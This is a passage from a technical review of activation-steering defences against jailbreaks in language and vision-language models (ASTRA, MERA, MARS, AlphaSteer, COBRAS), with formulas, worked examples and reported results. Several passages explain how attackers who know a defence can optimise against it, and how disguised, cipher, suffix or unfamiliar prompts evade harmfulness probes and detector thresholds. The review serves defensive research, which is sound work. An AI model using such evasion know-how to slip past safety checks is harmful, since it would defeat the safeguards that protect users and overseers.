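ASTRA also worked against GCG, a text-only attack that uses optimised nonsense suffixes, even though ASTRA's vector came from images. Attack success fell from 58% to 9% on MiniGPT-4, from 82% to 31% on Qwen2-VL and from 93% to 15% on LLaVA-1.5. On all three models, scores on XSTest's safe prompts stayed the same or rose slightly, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most about two points.

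Attackers who know the formula can optimise against it. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the vector, the centre and the strength, attacks still succeeded only 14 to 25% of the time on MiniGPT-4, but 58 to 69% of the time on Qwen2-VL, not far below the rate without a defence.

These experiments measure harmful and toxic replies, not refusals, and a model can avoid a harmful reply without refusing. They also compare ASTRA with earlier steering methods that use different vectors. Steering along ASTRA's vector at a fixed strength whenever the cosine is positive might have worked as well.

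### MERA: moving just far enough

ASTRA's push can take an activation well past the centre. In the example, the activation started 1.6 units from the centre along $v$ and moved back 2.53. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA, a method that instead aims for the smallest sufficient push. MERA reduces wrong answers on classification tasks. It uses a linear probe to estimate the model's error, defined as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label, and steers only if the estimate is above a threshold $\theta$.

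The push $u$ is the solution to

$$\min_u\ \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(h+u) \le \theta$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights. Any part of $u$ at right angles to $w$ would make the push longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest push lies along $w$:

$$u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w\cdot h \le \theta \\[4pt] \dfrac{\theta - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w\cdot h > \theta \end{cases}$$

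After a push, the estimate equals $\theta$. If the probe outputs a probability through a sigmoid, the same solution applies to the raw score, with the threshold also converted to a raw score.

To compare the two rules, let MERA's probe measure the position along the same $v$, counted from the same centre, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Activation | Position along $v$ | ASTRA's push | MERA's push |
|---|---|---|---|
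| (3, −1) | 1.6 | 2.53 | 1.1 |
| (2, −1) | 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.3 |
| (1.5, −1) | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

MERA's push grows smoothly from zero as the activation crosses the threshold. ASTRA's push is already large just past the centre, because the formula uses the activation's angle from the centre, not its distance. The example exaggerates this jump because all four activations lie on one line through the centre, so the cosine can only be 0.8 or −0.8. Real activations differ in thousands of other directions, so their cosines vary more gradually.

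The threshold now determines both when to steer and how far, so MERA has a careful procedure for choosing it. Hedström and colleagues try ten values on a separate set of labelled examples. They accept a value only if accuracy rises by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $K$ is the number of values tried, $N$ the number of examples and $\delta$ the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. With ten values and a risk of 1%, accuracy must rise by more than 6.2 points if there are 1,000 examples and by 19.5 points if there are 100. If no threshold passes, MERA never steers on that task.

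As expected from such a strict test, MERA often applied no steering. Hedström and colleagues tried six small models on five datasets, with two ways of reading off the answer. Of the 60 results, 24 were better than without steering, 34 were unchanged and two were very slightly worse. Some gains were large. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one Llama model lost 5% of its accuracy with a constant difference-in-means push, whereas MERA's rule with the same kind of vector closed 52% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Some of that difference may come from MERA steering every layer, while the constant push used only one.

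Hedström and colleagues suggest refusal as a future application of MERA. Its formula looks ideal for this because simple geometry gives the same formula for the strength AdaSteer needs. In the first worked example, a prompt was at position 1.2 along the refusal direction, and the model refused from position 3 upward. MERA's rule, if reversed to raise a score instead of lowering it, would give a push of 1.8, just enough to reach position 3.

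But the rule would also push every harmless prompt to position 3. A harmless prompt and a successful jailbreak both have low positions along the refusal direction, because the model is about to answer both. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note more generally that MERA assumes the texts to be left alone are the same as the texts that show the target behaviour. This assumption holds when the target is a correct answer, because an already correct answer needs no push, but it fails when the target is a refusal, because the prompts to leave alone are mostly ones the model should answer.

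A harmfulness probe doesn't solve the problem either, because MERA would make the model represent harmful prompts as less harmful, which might make an answer more likely. ASTRA avoids this because its vector represents the effect of the attack, not the harmfulness of the request. For refusal, MERA's rule would need a second score to select which prompts to steer, and that score would be the separate gate these schemes were supposed to avoid.

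### MARS: distance to a typical refusal

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) presents MARS, a method that steers toward refusal using the activation's distances to two centroids. One centroid is the average activation for harmless prompts that the model answers, and the other is the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. MARS takes its refusal direction from text prompts and applies it to images and videos, so the developer doesn't need to collect harmful images.

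Images create a complication. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images lie well toward the refusal side, simply because they are images. MARS therefore subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured pictures, which have visual structure but no meaning. Let $h_c$ be the centred activation, $\hat d$ the refusal direction at unit length, and $c_{\text{acc}}$ and $c_{\text{ref}}$ the two centroids. MARS first calculates

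$$s = \max(0,\ h_c\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d, \qquad \rho = \min\bigl(\lVert h_c - c_{\text{acc}}\rVert,\ \lVert h_c - c_{\text{ref}}\rVert\bigr)$$

and then steers with

$$h' = h + \frac{\rho}{\lVert s\rVert}\,s$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The idea behind $\rho$ is to keep the push within a distance at which the model has seen activations before.

The formula appears to depend on how far the activation points toward refusal, but that quantity cancels. Dividing $s$ by its own length leaves only $\hat d$, so the rule is really

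$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \rho\,\hat d & \text{if } h_c\cdot\hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This method is an on-off switch with a variable strength. Suppose the refusal centroid is at (1.5, 2) and the other centroid is at (−1.5, −2), so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A centred activation at (1.2, −1) has position −0.08 and gets no push. One at (1.4, −1) has position 0.04 and gets a push of 3.0, its distance to the refusal centroid. That moves it to position 3.04, past the centroid's position of 2.5.

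The strength is also an imperfect measure of how much steering an activation needs. An activation exactly at the refusal centroid gets no steering, which makes sense because it already looks like a refusal. But $\rho$ includes distance in every direction, so an image with an unusual subject may get stronger steering than an ordinary one with the same position along $\hat d$.

D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS by having models write captions for safe and unsafe images, counting stock phrases such as "I am sorry" as refusals. MMMU is a test of reasoning about images. Each cell gives the result before and after steering:

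| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3% | 0.1 → 1.3% | 39.8 → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1% | 0.1 → 7.3% | 50.1 → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4% | 0.5 → 10.3% | 51.3 → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5% | 0.1 → 2.2% | 50.8 → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1% | 0.1 → 0.6% | 50.8 → 38.2% |

MARS greatly increased refusals of unsafe images on all five models. AdaSteer, which D'Incà and colleagues also ran with directions from text, raised them by less than five points on each. MARS also raised refusals when unsafe videos accompanied innocent-looking questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL. Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU accuracy, although D'Incà and colleagues call its over-refusal modest.

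Their ablations again show that the reference point matters. Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Removing the $\max$ hardly changed refusals on the three models tested, but lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMMU by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Without the $\max$, safe images are pushed away from refusal instead of being left unchanged, so even a push in that direction lowers accuracy. None of these ablations replaces $\rho$ with a constant, which would show whether the distance rule is better than one well-chosen strength.

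### AlphaSteer: making the push vanish on harmless prompts

ASTRA, MERA and MARS all set the push to zero on one side of a boundary. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, have no such boundary. They learn a matrix $\Delta$, a grid of numbers that turns each activation into its own push:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should produce almost nothing for a harmless prompt and the refusal vector $r$ for a harmful one. Sheng and colleagues write it as a product, $\Delta = WP$, where $P$ removes whatever harmless activations have in common and $W$ builds the refusal vector from what remains.

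To find $P$, they collect activations for many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. Its null space, in the sense used here, consists of all directions at right angles to every one of those activations. If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors that span these directions, then

$$P = UU^{\top}$$

projects any activation onto the null space. A harmless activation from the collection has no component there, so $Ph = 0$, and $WPh = 0$ no matter what $W$ is. The protection also extends to any weighted sum of those activations, because the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections.

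The null space can be found from $H_bH_b^{\top}$, which is easier to work with than the whole collection because it has only as many rows and columns as an activation has numbers. Its eigenvectors are directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue measures how large the harmless activations' components are along that direction. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. With enough varied prompts, harmless activations have at least a small component along every direction, so in practice $U$ has to include directions with small eigenvalues too, which makes the push on harmless prompts nearly zero instead of exactly zero.

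Suppose harmless activations with only two numbers all lie on the line through (2, 1), such as (4, 2) and (−2, −1). The null space is the line at right angles to it, through (1, −2), and

$$P = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns (4, 2) into (0, 0), as intended. The harmful activation (3, −1) becomes (1, −2), which is nonzero, so a steering push can be computed from it.

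### Rebuilding the refusal vector

The second step is a regression. Let the columns of $H_m$ be activations for harmful prompts, and let $R$ be a matrix of the same width in which every column is $r$. Sheng and colleagues choose $W$ to minimise

$$\lVert WPH_m - R\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert WP\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the pushes on harmful prompts are from the refusal vector. The second penalizes large values in the matrix, with weight $\beta$. If harmful activations lie only slightly outside the harmless region, the matrix has to amplify that small difference to the full length of $r$. It would then also amplify any small remainder that $P$ leaves on a harmless prompt. The penalty limits this amplification, but it also makes the pushes on harmful prompts somewhat weaker.

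No step-by-step training is necessary, because the minimum has a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$(WPH_m - R)H_m^{\top}P + \beta\,WP = 0$$

and solving for $W$ gives

$$W = RH_m^{\top}P\,\bigl(PH_mH_m^{\top}P + \beta P\bigr)^{+}$$

The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. It is needed here because $P$ maps some directions to zero, which no inverse can undo.

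### The score hidden in the matrix

AlphaSteer has no explicit score, yet it behaves exactly as if it had one. Every column of $R$ is the same vector $r$, so the formula for $W$ can only produce multiples of $r$. The whole matrix therefore reduces to

$$\Delta h = (a\cdot h)\,r$$

for a single vector $a$ that depends on the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts and the penalty. The number $a\cdot h$ is a linear score, and the steering strength is $\lambda(a\cdot h)$. In effect, the regression trains a probe that should output 1 on every harmful prompt, while the null space forces it to output roughly 0 on harmless ones.

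In the two-number example, take (3, −1) as the only harmful prompt and no penalty. Then $a$ = (0.2, −0.4), and with $r$ = (3, 4) and $\lambda = 1$ the pushes are:

| Activation | Score | Push |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), harmless, in the collection | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1), harmful, in the collection | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (3.5, 0.5), halfway between these two | 0.5 | (1.5, 2) |
| (1, −3), further from the harmless line | 1.4 | (4.2, 5.6) |
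| (2, 2), on the other side of that line | −0.4 | (−1.2, −1.6) |

AlphaSteer is a graded scheme, so a prompt halfway between a harmless and a harmful one gets half the push. Its strength has no upper or lower limit. A strange enough prompt could get several times the normal push, and one on the far side of the harmless region gets a push away from refusal. AdaSteer clips its strengths to prevent such extremes, and DSAS can't exceed its maximum because its strength depends on a probability, which can't exceed 1.

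A penalty of $\beta = 5$ would halve every score in this example, and doubling $\lambda$ would restore the pushes. The developer still has to tune this global strength, just as DSAS needs a multiplier. But raising $\lambda$ has no effect on a harmless prompt whose score is exactly zero, whereas doubling the DSAS multiplier doubles the push on a harmless prompt with a probability of 0.1. AlphaSteer's scores on new harmless prompts are only close to zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ will still do damage.

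The same geometry limits what AlphaSteer can stop. If a jailbreak disguises a request so that its activation is a weighted sum of harmless activations, the projection removes all of it, and no choice of $W$ or $\lambda$ can make the model refuse. The projection also protects a harmless borderline prompt only if the collection contains prompts that use the same directions, so everyday instructions alone may not cover questions about killing a Python process.

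Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on refusal, using a range of jailbreaks and general benchmarks, and report much better defence against the attacks without a loss of general ability. The idea also seems to work for models that accept images. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, NullSteer, which lowered attack success on MiniGPT-4 by more than 15% on average and kept general performance about the same. For toxicity, however, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that DSAS gave a better trade-off than AlphaSteer.

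### Whether the matrix has too many parameters

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that AlphaSteer has too many parameters. The number grows with the square of the activation's length, so a matrix for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or almost 17 million, while a DSAS probe for the same layer has 4,097 parameters. With so many parameters, AlphaSteer is likely to overfit when there is little data.

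The penalty in the regression is a partial answer, because it discourages large entries that only a few examples support. A better answer is that every push is a multiple of the refusal vector $r$, which is fixed before the regression, so the regression determines only the vector $a$. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is at most 4,096 numbers, about as many as in a DSAS probe, and the null space restricts them further. The matrix's 17 million entries are copies of these numbers, scaled by the entries of $r$. A developer could store $a$ and $r$ instead of the matrix and get identical steering.

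AlphaSteer does need a lot of data, as the objection says, but mainly to estimate the null space rather than to fit the regression. A set of $N$ activations spans at most $N$ dimensions, so with 3,000 harmless prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation, at least 1,096 directions look unused, even if other harmless prompts often use them. The regression can then build its score from those directions, in which case steering pushes new harmless prompts toward refusal.

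The problem is far worse with 32 texts per set, the number DSAS uses in its main toxicity experiments. The harmless texts would then span at most 32 dimensions and give no information about the other 4,064. A probe trained on so few examples can also go wrong, but it is trained on both classes and can learn what separates them. AlphaSteer first has to find directions in which the activations of harmless prompts have almost no component, and that takes thousands of examples. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so this is more a practical burden for refusal steering than a fundamental obstacle, provided the collection includes plenty of borderline prompts.

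## Whether a score can say how much steering a prompt needs

Every graded scheme sets the steering strength using numbers computed from the prompt's activations, but the numbers differ between schemes. DSAS uses the probability that a text is of the unwanted kind, while AdaSteer uses positions along two directions. On some prompts, one scheme's numbers would lead to strong steering and the other's to weak steering.

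### Four quantities

A score could be an estimate of any of these:

- how likely the prompt is to be harmful
- how severe the harm would be if the model answered
- how close the model already is to refusing
- the required strength, meaning the smallest push that makes the model refuse

Most probes can't separate the first two because researchers train them on yes-or-no labels. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reach an F1 score of 99% on one set of jailbreaks, but they predict only harmful or harmless. The paper notes that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores. A request for pirated films and a request for a nerve agent could both get a probability of 0.99.

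Other work rates severity directly. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, gives each query a severity from 1 to 5 and records refusal separately. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades replies on a scale that mixes severity with likelihood, so a moderate harm counts as "Low" if it is unlikely and "Moderate" if it has a non-trivial likelihood. Severity is a good reason to refuse at a lower probability of harm, but not to steer more strongly, because a model may be so close to refusing the nerve-agent request that very little steering is enough.

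Closeness to refusal is the best guide to how much steering a prompt needs, but it is imperfect, because two prompts at the same position need different strengths if the model starts refusing them at different points.

To see the schemes disagree, take the earlier scale, on which the model refuses from position 3 upward and a unit of strength moves a prompt by one. The probability ramp is $8p$, the switch applies 8 when $p > 0.5$, and the position rule applies whatever takes the prompt to 3:

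| Prompt | Probability of harm | Position | Strength it should get | Ramp | Switch | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful request | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 7.6 | 8 | 1 |
| The same request in disguise | 0.45 | −3 | 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary question | 0.02 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

The disguise lowers the probe's confidence that the prompt is harmful and also moves the prompt away from refusal. The ramp therefore steers the disguised version less, although it needs more steering, and the model still answers it. The position rule handles both harmful versions correctly but makes the model refuse the ordinary question, which is why AdaSteer needs its second score. A switch with a threshold of 0.1 would handle all three prompts correctly, though it would steer the blunt request eight times as strongly as necessary.

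Ciphers may be a real example. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of AdaSteer, the three models refused 75 to 88% of cipher prompts with AdaSteer and none with CAST's switch. CAST also uses different vectors, so its failure could come from the score, the threshold or the steering itself.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The main evidence that harmfulness and closeness to refusal don't always rise and fall together comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from AdaSteer's. If the two always moved together, one score would be enough to measure both.

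They compared activations at two tokens: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. They had noticed that removing this formatting made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms there. At each token they located the average refused harmful prompt and the average answered harmless prompt. Then they checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to:

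| Prompt | Last token of the request | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | closer to harmful | closer to answered |
| Harmless, but refused | closer to harmless | closer to refused |

Activations at the end of the request group by content, while those a few tokens later group by what the model is about to do. On Llama 2, Zhao, Huang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

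Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's normal answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

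The first result is strong, because a push toward refusing should not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because, as a reader of the team's online summary pointed out, "No" answers the question rather than refusing to. In the team's example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction also gave "No", which is the wrong answer. The refusal direction may just favour negative words, so the test doesn't show that it leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged.

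The team found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *HARC* (2026) finds that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins, so a defence can't rely on a high harmfulness score.

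AdaSteer measures both harmfulness and closeness to refusal at the last token of the prompt, where refusal dominates. That could be one reason its harmfulness measure separated attacks from ordinary prompts so poorly on Qwen2.5. Measuring harmfulness at the end of the request, and only closeness to refusal at the end of the prompt, would fit the evidence better.

*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two readings. It estimates the probability of harm and the probability of refusal, then subtracts the second from the first. With invented values:

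| Prompt | Harm | Refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about to be refused | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Harmful, about to be answered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, about to be answered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harmless, about to be refused | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The difference has the right sign for steering in all four cases, but it is a poor measure of how strongly to steer because probabilities flatten out at the extremes. Lowering the refusal probability from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the difference by less than 0.01, but the raw score drops from −4.6 to −6.9, and the prompt with the lower score may need much stronger steering. The two readings may also differ in reliability. In *Latent Safety Probes*, the harmfulness reading stayed accurate while the accuracy of the refusal reading varied.

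The harmfulness score alone could be a misleading guide to how much steering a prompt needs. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares internal harmfulness scores with the outcomes of 100 disguised harmful prompts on three models. The successful jailbreaks tended to have lower scores than the failed ones. This makes sense if models refuse what they represent as most harmful, but it means that steering that increases with the score would tend to be weakest on the prompts that get through. The paper counts any fluent reply that isn't a refusal as a success, whether or not the reply is harmful. That is a flaw in a measure of harm, but it suits this purpose because steering is supposed to produce refusals.

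### Why good ranking is not enough

Even if a score measures the right quantity, its values also have to be accurate, which AUROC doesn't measure. An on-off switch only needs them to be accurate at its threshold, but graded steering needs accurate values across the whole range where its strength varies.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested five probes each for deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation is high-stakes, all on Llama-3.1-8B. They used AUROC because no threshold was comparable across kinds of probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data. For instance, logistic regression gives scores centred at zero, while a raw projection onto a difference in means can be centred anywhere. A ramp fitted to one probe must therefore be refitted for another.

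The scores also ranked texts less accurately on unfamiliar data. For high-stakes situations, AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.996 on texts like the training data and between 0.686 and 0.774 on real conversations. The size of the drop may differ for refusal, because only one model was tested and harmfulness was not among the behaviours.

Their results also suggest that the same vector may not be best for both reading and steering. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best on unfamiliar data, but a difference in means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. For two behaviours, the best layer for detection came nine or ten layers after the last layer they steered. A scheme that took its score from that later layer would have to process the prompt once without steering, then again with steering.

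Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show how far a threshold can drift even for a harmfulness probe. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts and set its threshold so that 5% of curated instructions would trigger it. Then they applied it to harmless prompts from real users and to twelve families of jailbreaks. The last two columns compare the original threshold with one reset on real users' prompts:

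| Model | Real users' prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, original threshold | Jailbreaks caught, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false-alarm rate was two to four times the intended one, and correcting it lowered detection by 20 to 36 points. This is a problem for a ramp as well as for on-off gating. If real users' harmless prompts score higher than curated ones, a ramp steers all of them more strongly, including those below the on-off threshold.

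*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) studies detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Several detectors ranked prompts well but performed poorly when very few false alarms were allowed. The paper treats this as a likely calibration problem and suggests testing temperature scaling, which recalibrates scores by dividing each raw score by a constant. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change how many attacks a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate. It can, however, bring the scores closer to real probabilities, which is useful for a ramp.

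A low average calibration error can also hide a very high error on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the text classifier Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on attacks alone. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would show some error on attacks alone, because it would be uncertain about some of them. But 0.907 is far too large to come from that uncertainty, and it means the classifier was rating attacks as harmless with high confidence. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' calibration check on DSAS also pooled toxic and non-toxic comments, so its small error doesn't rule out the same problem on disguised prompts.

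### How a score error changes the strength

Suppose a probe's probabilities are all 0.1 too low. With a maximum strength of 10 and a switch at 0.5:

| Correct probability | Probe's output | Strength with the switch | Strength with the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0, unchanged | 2 → 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 → 0 | 5.5 → 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10, unchanged | 9 → 8 |

The switch makes no error on most prompts and a complete one on a few, while the ramp makes a small error on all of them. If the correct probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a tenth of the prompts cross the threshold and lose 10 each, so the average loss of strength is 1 for the switch, about the same as for the ramp. More generally, for a small error $\delta$ and a maximum strength $\lambda_{\max}$, the average change is about

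$$\lambda_{\max}\,\delta\,f(\theta)\ \text{ for the switch}, \qquad \lambda_{\max}\,\delta\ \text{ for the ramp}$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the density of prompts at the threshold (1 if they spread evenly). The switch does better if most scores are near 0 or 1 and worse if many prompts crowd around the threshold.

Scores do sometimes crowd near the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, layer by layer. Against one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly the whole family scored just below the first threshold, so a tiny change in the threshold switched the defence on or off for nearly all of these attacks. A ramp would have given them almost the same steering strength before and after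 the change, and the model would have refused them only if that intermediate strength was enough.

What matters in the end is the mistakes, and here the switch has an advantage. Take the earlier losses of 9 for answering a harmful prompt and 1 for refusing a harmless one, which put the best threshold at 0.1. Suppose again that probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, that required strengths spread evenly from 0 to 10 whatever the probability, and that steering has no side effects. The average loss per prompt is then:

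| Rule | Correct scores | Scores 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at 0.1, strength 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, $10p$ | 1.67 | 2.07 |

The same score error adds 0.05 to the loss with the switch and 0.40 with the ramp. The switch's new mistakes are all on prompts with a 0.1 to 0.2 probability of being harmful, where answering and refusing have almost the same expected loss. With the ramp, the model also stops refusing some prompts with a probability of 0.9, where the expected loss is 8.1 for answering and only 0.1 for refusing. Even with correct scores, the ramp has a higher loss than the switch because it steers too weakly on many harmful prompts.

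This example favors the switch because it ignores side effects, even though the switch steers 90% of all prompts at full strength. Large side effects could reverse the result. Still, the example shows that a gradual rule isn't necessarily safer when the score is noisy, contrary to a common intuition. A gradual rule makes the strength less sensitive to score errors near the threshold but more sensitive to them everywhere else.

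### Prompts unlike the reference data

All this assumes that the score is meaningful for the prompt, which it may not be if the prompt is unlike anything in the data behind the score. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) handles this case explicitly. Its method, COBRAS, compares each activation with examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and steers toward the desired examples and away from the undesired ones. It weights the examples using a Schrödinger bridge, a mathematical way to find the most likely random paths from one set of points to another.

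The strength is a product of two factors that other schemes usually merge. The alignment coefficient is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa\cos(x,\mu)}}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\mu$ points from the undesired average to the desired one, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the strength changes. With $\kappa = 5$, a cosine of −0.2 gives 0.88, 0 gives 0.5 and 0.2 gives 0.12, so an activation that already points the right way gets little steering.

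The support gate measures whether the prompt resembles the examples at all. COBRAS calculates how close the prompt is to both sets of examples and finds the fraction $\rho$ of reference prompts that are closer. For a chosen coverage $c$, the gate is

$$g = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-\rho}{1-c}\right)$$

With a coverage of 0.7, a prompt more unusual than 60% of the reference prompts gets full steering, one more unusual than 85% gets half, and one more unusual than all of them gets none. COBRAS calculates the gate once per prompt and the alignment coefficient for every token. It multiplies the two by the activation's angle from $\mu$ and a global constant to get the total size of the push.

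Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity in four models, but not on refusal of harmful requests. To test unfamiliar prompts, they fitted the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured its effect on other tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Truthful and informative answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
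|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS without the gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS with the gate | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

Without the gate, steering for truthfulness almost destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. The gate prevented this damage but lowered the score on the original task by 3.3 points. It may have worked partly because the mathematics and general-knowledge prompts were easy to distinguish from TruthfulQA, since they also had a different format, with worked examples before each question. On two sets of trivia questions in the TruthfulQA format, the gate still applied 50% and 31% of the steering on average, at a coverage of 0.7.

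Dalili and colleagues also tried a much sharper gate based on the distance to nearby undesired examples. It is almost a switch, giving 88% of the steering to a prompt 1% inside the cut-off distance and 12% to one 1% outside. Raising the percentile that sets the cut-off from 98 to 99.5 reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. With the gradual gate, raising the coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced accuracy only from 49.7% to 43.6%. This is some evidence for gradual rules, but the two gates also used different reference data, and they attribute part of the sharp gate's sensitivity to that difference.

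Steering less on unfamiliar prompts is a sensible default for truthfulness, since a mathematics problem doesn't need it. This default is much less clearly safe for refusal, because unfamiliar prompts include ciphers, rare languages and new jailbreaks as well as new kinds of harmless question. Without steering, the only defence against such an attack is the model's own training, and the models in AdaSteer's tests answered every cipher prompt.

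With the losses of 9 and 1, answering unfamiliar prompts is the better default as long as fewer than one in ten of them are harmful. That is probably true in ordinary traffic. But if unfamiliarity turns the defence off, attackers who know this have a reason to make their prompts unfamiliar, which could raise the harmful share above one in ten.

The other schemes also have default strengths, though most are unintended. A DSAS probe score near 0.5 gives about half strength. AdaSteer applies its maximum rejection strength to prompts far enough from refusal, and AlphaSteer's steering strength can grow without limit when a prompt's activations lie in unusual directions. None of these defaults depends on whether the prompt resembles the data used to fit the score.

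Developers could instead treat low support as a reason to run another check. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a perplexity filter, which flags unusual text, caught 100% of the suffix attacks that MTK mostly missed on Llama 2, with about 1% false alarms. The filter caught only 17% on average across all twelve families, so it could supplement an internal score but not replace it.

Adding examples of a new attack to the reference data can improve detection of that attack, but it can also lower detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts on Llama 3 with attacks similar to the suffix attacks, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

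## Whether refusal responds gradually to steering strength

Graded steering is of little use if intermediate strengths have no effect, even when the probe score is accurate. When researchers steer a set of prompts at increasing strengths, the refusal rate usually rises over a range of strengths. This can happen even if no single prompt responds gradually, because each prompt may switch abruptly from answered to refused at a different strength.

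### One prompt and many prompts

A simple account of a single prompt is that each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal. If $p$ is now the probability that the model refuses, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\lambda$$

where $a$ is the model's leaning before steering and $b$ is the effect of one unit of strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that this relation fits traits such as narcissism well, until the strength becomes very large.

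With $a = -6$ and $b = 2$, the probability of refusal is 0.12 at strength 2, 0.50 at strength 3 and 0.88 at strength 4. A model that always picks the more likely option switches from answering to refusing at strength 3. If the model instead samples its replies at random, as most chat services do, it refuses more often as strength increases but still answers sometimes at all three strengths. This gradual response offers weak protection, because an attacker who sends the same prompt five times at strength 3 has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.

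Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar S-curve for a simplified language model. They show that the strength at which a word's probability peaks differs between prompts, which they take as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt. They also tested 12 concepts on real models and got mostly S-shaped curves, but none of the concepts was refusal. Each curve averages over 12 prompts with 32 replies each, so it can't show how abruptly the replies to any one prompt changed.

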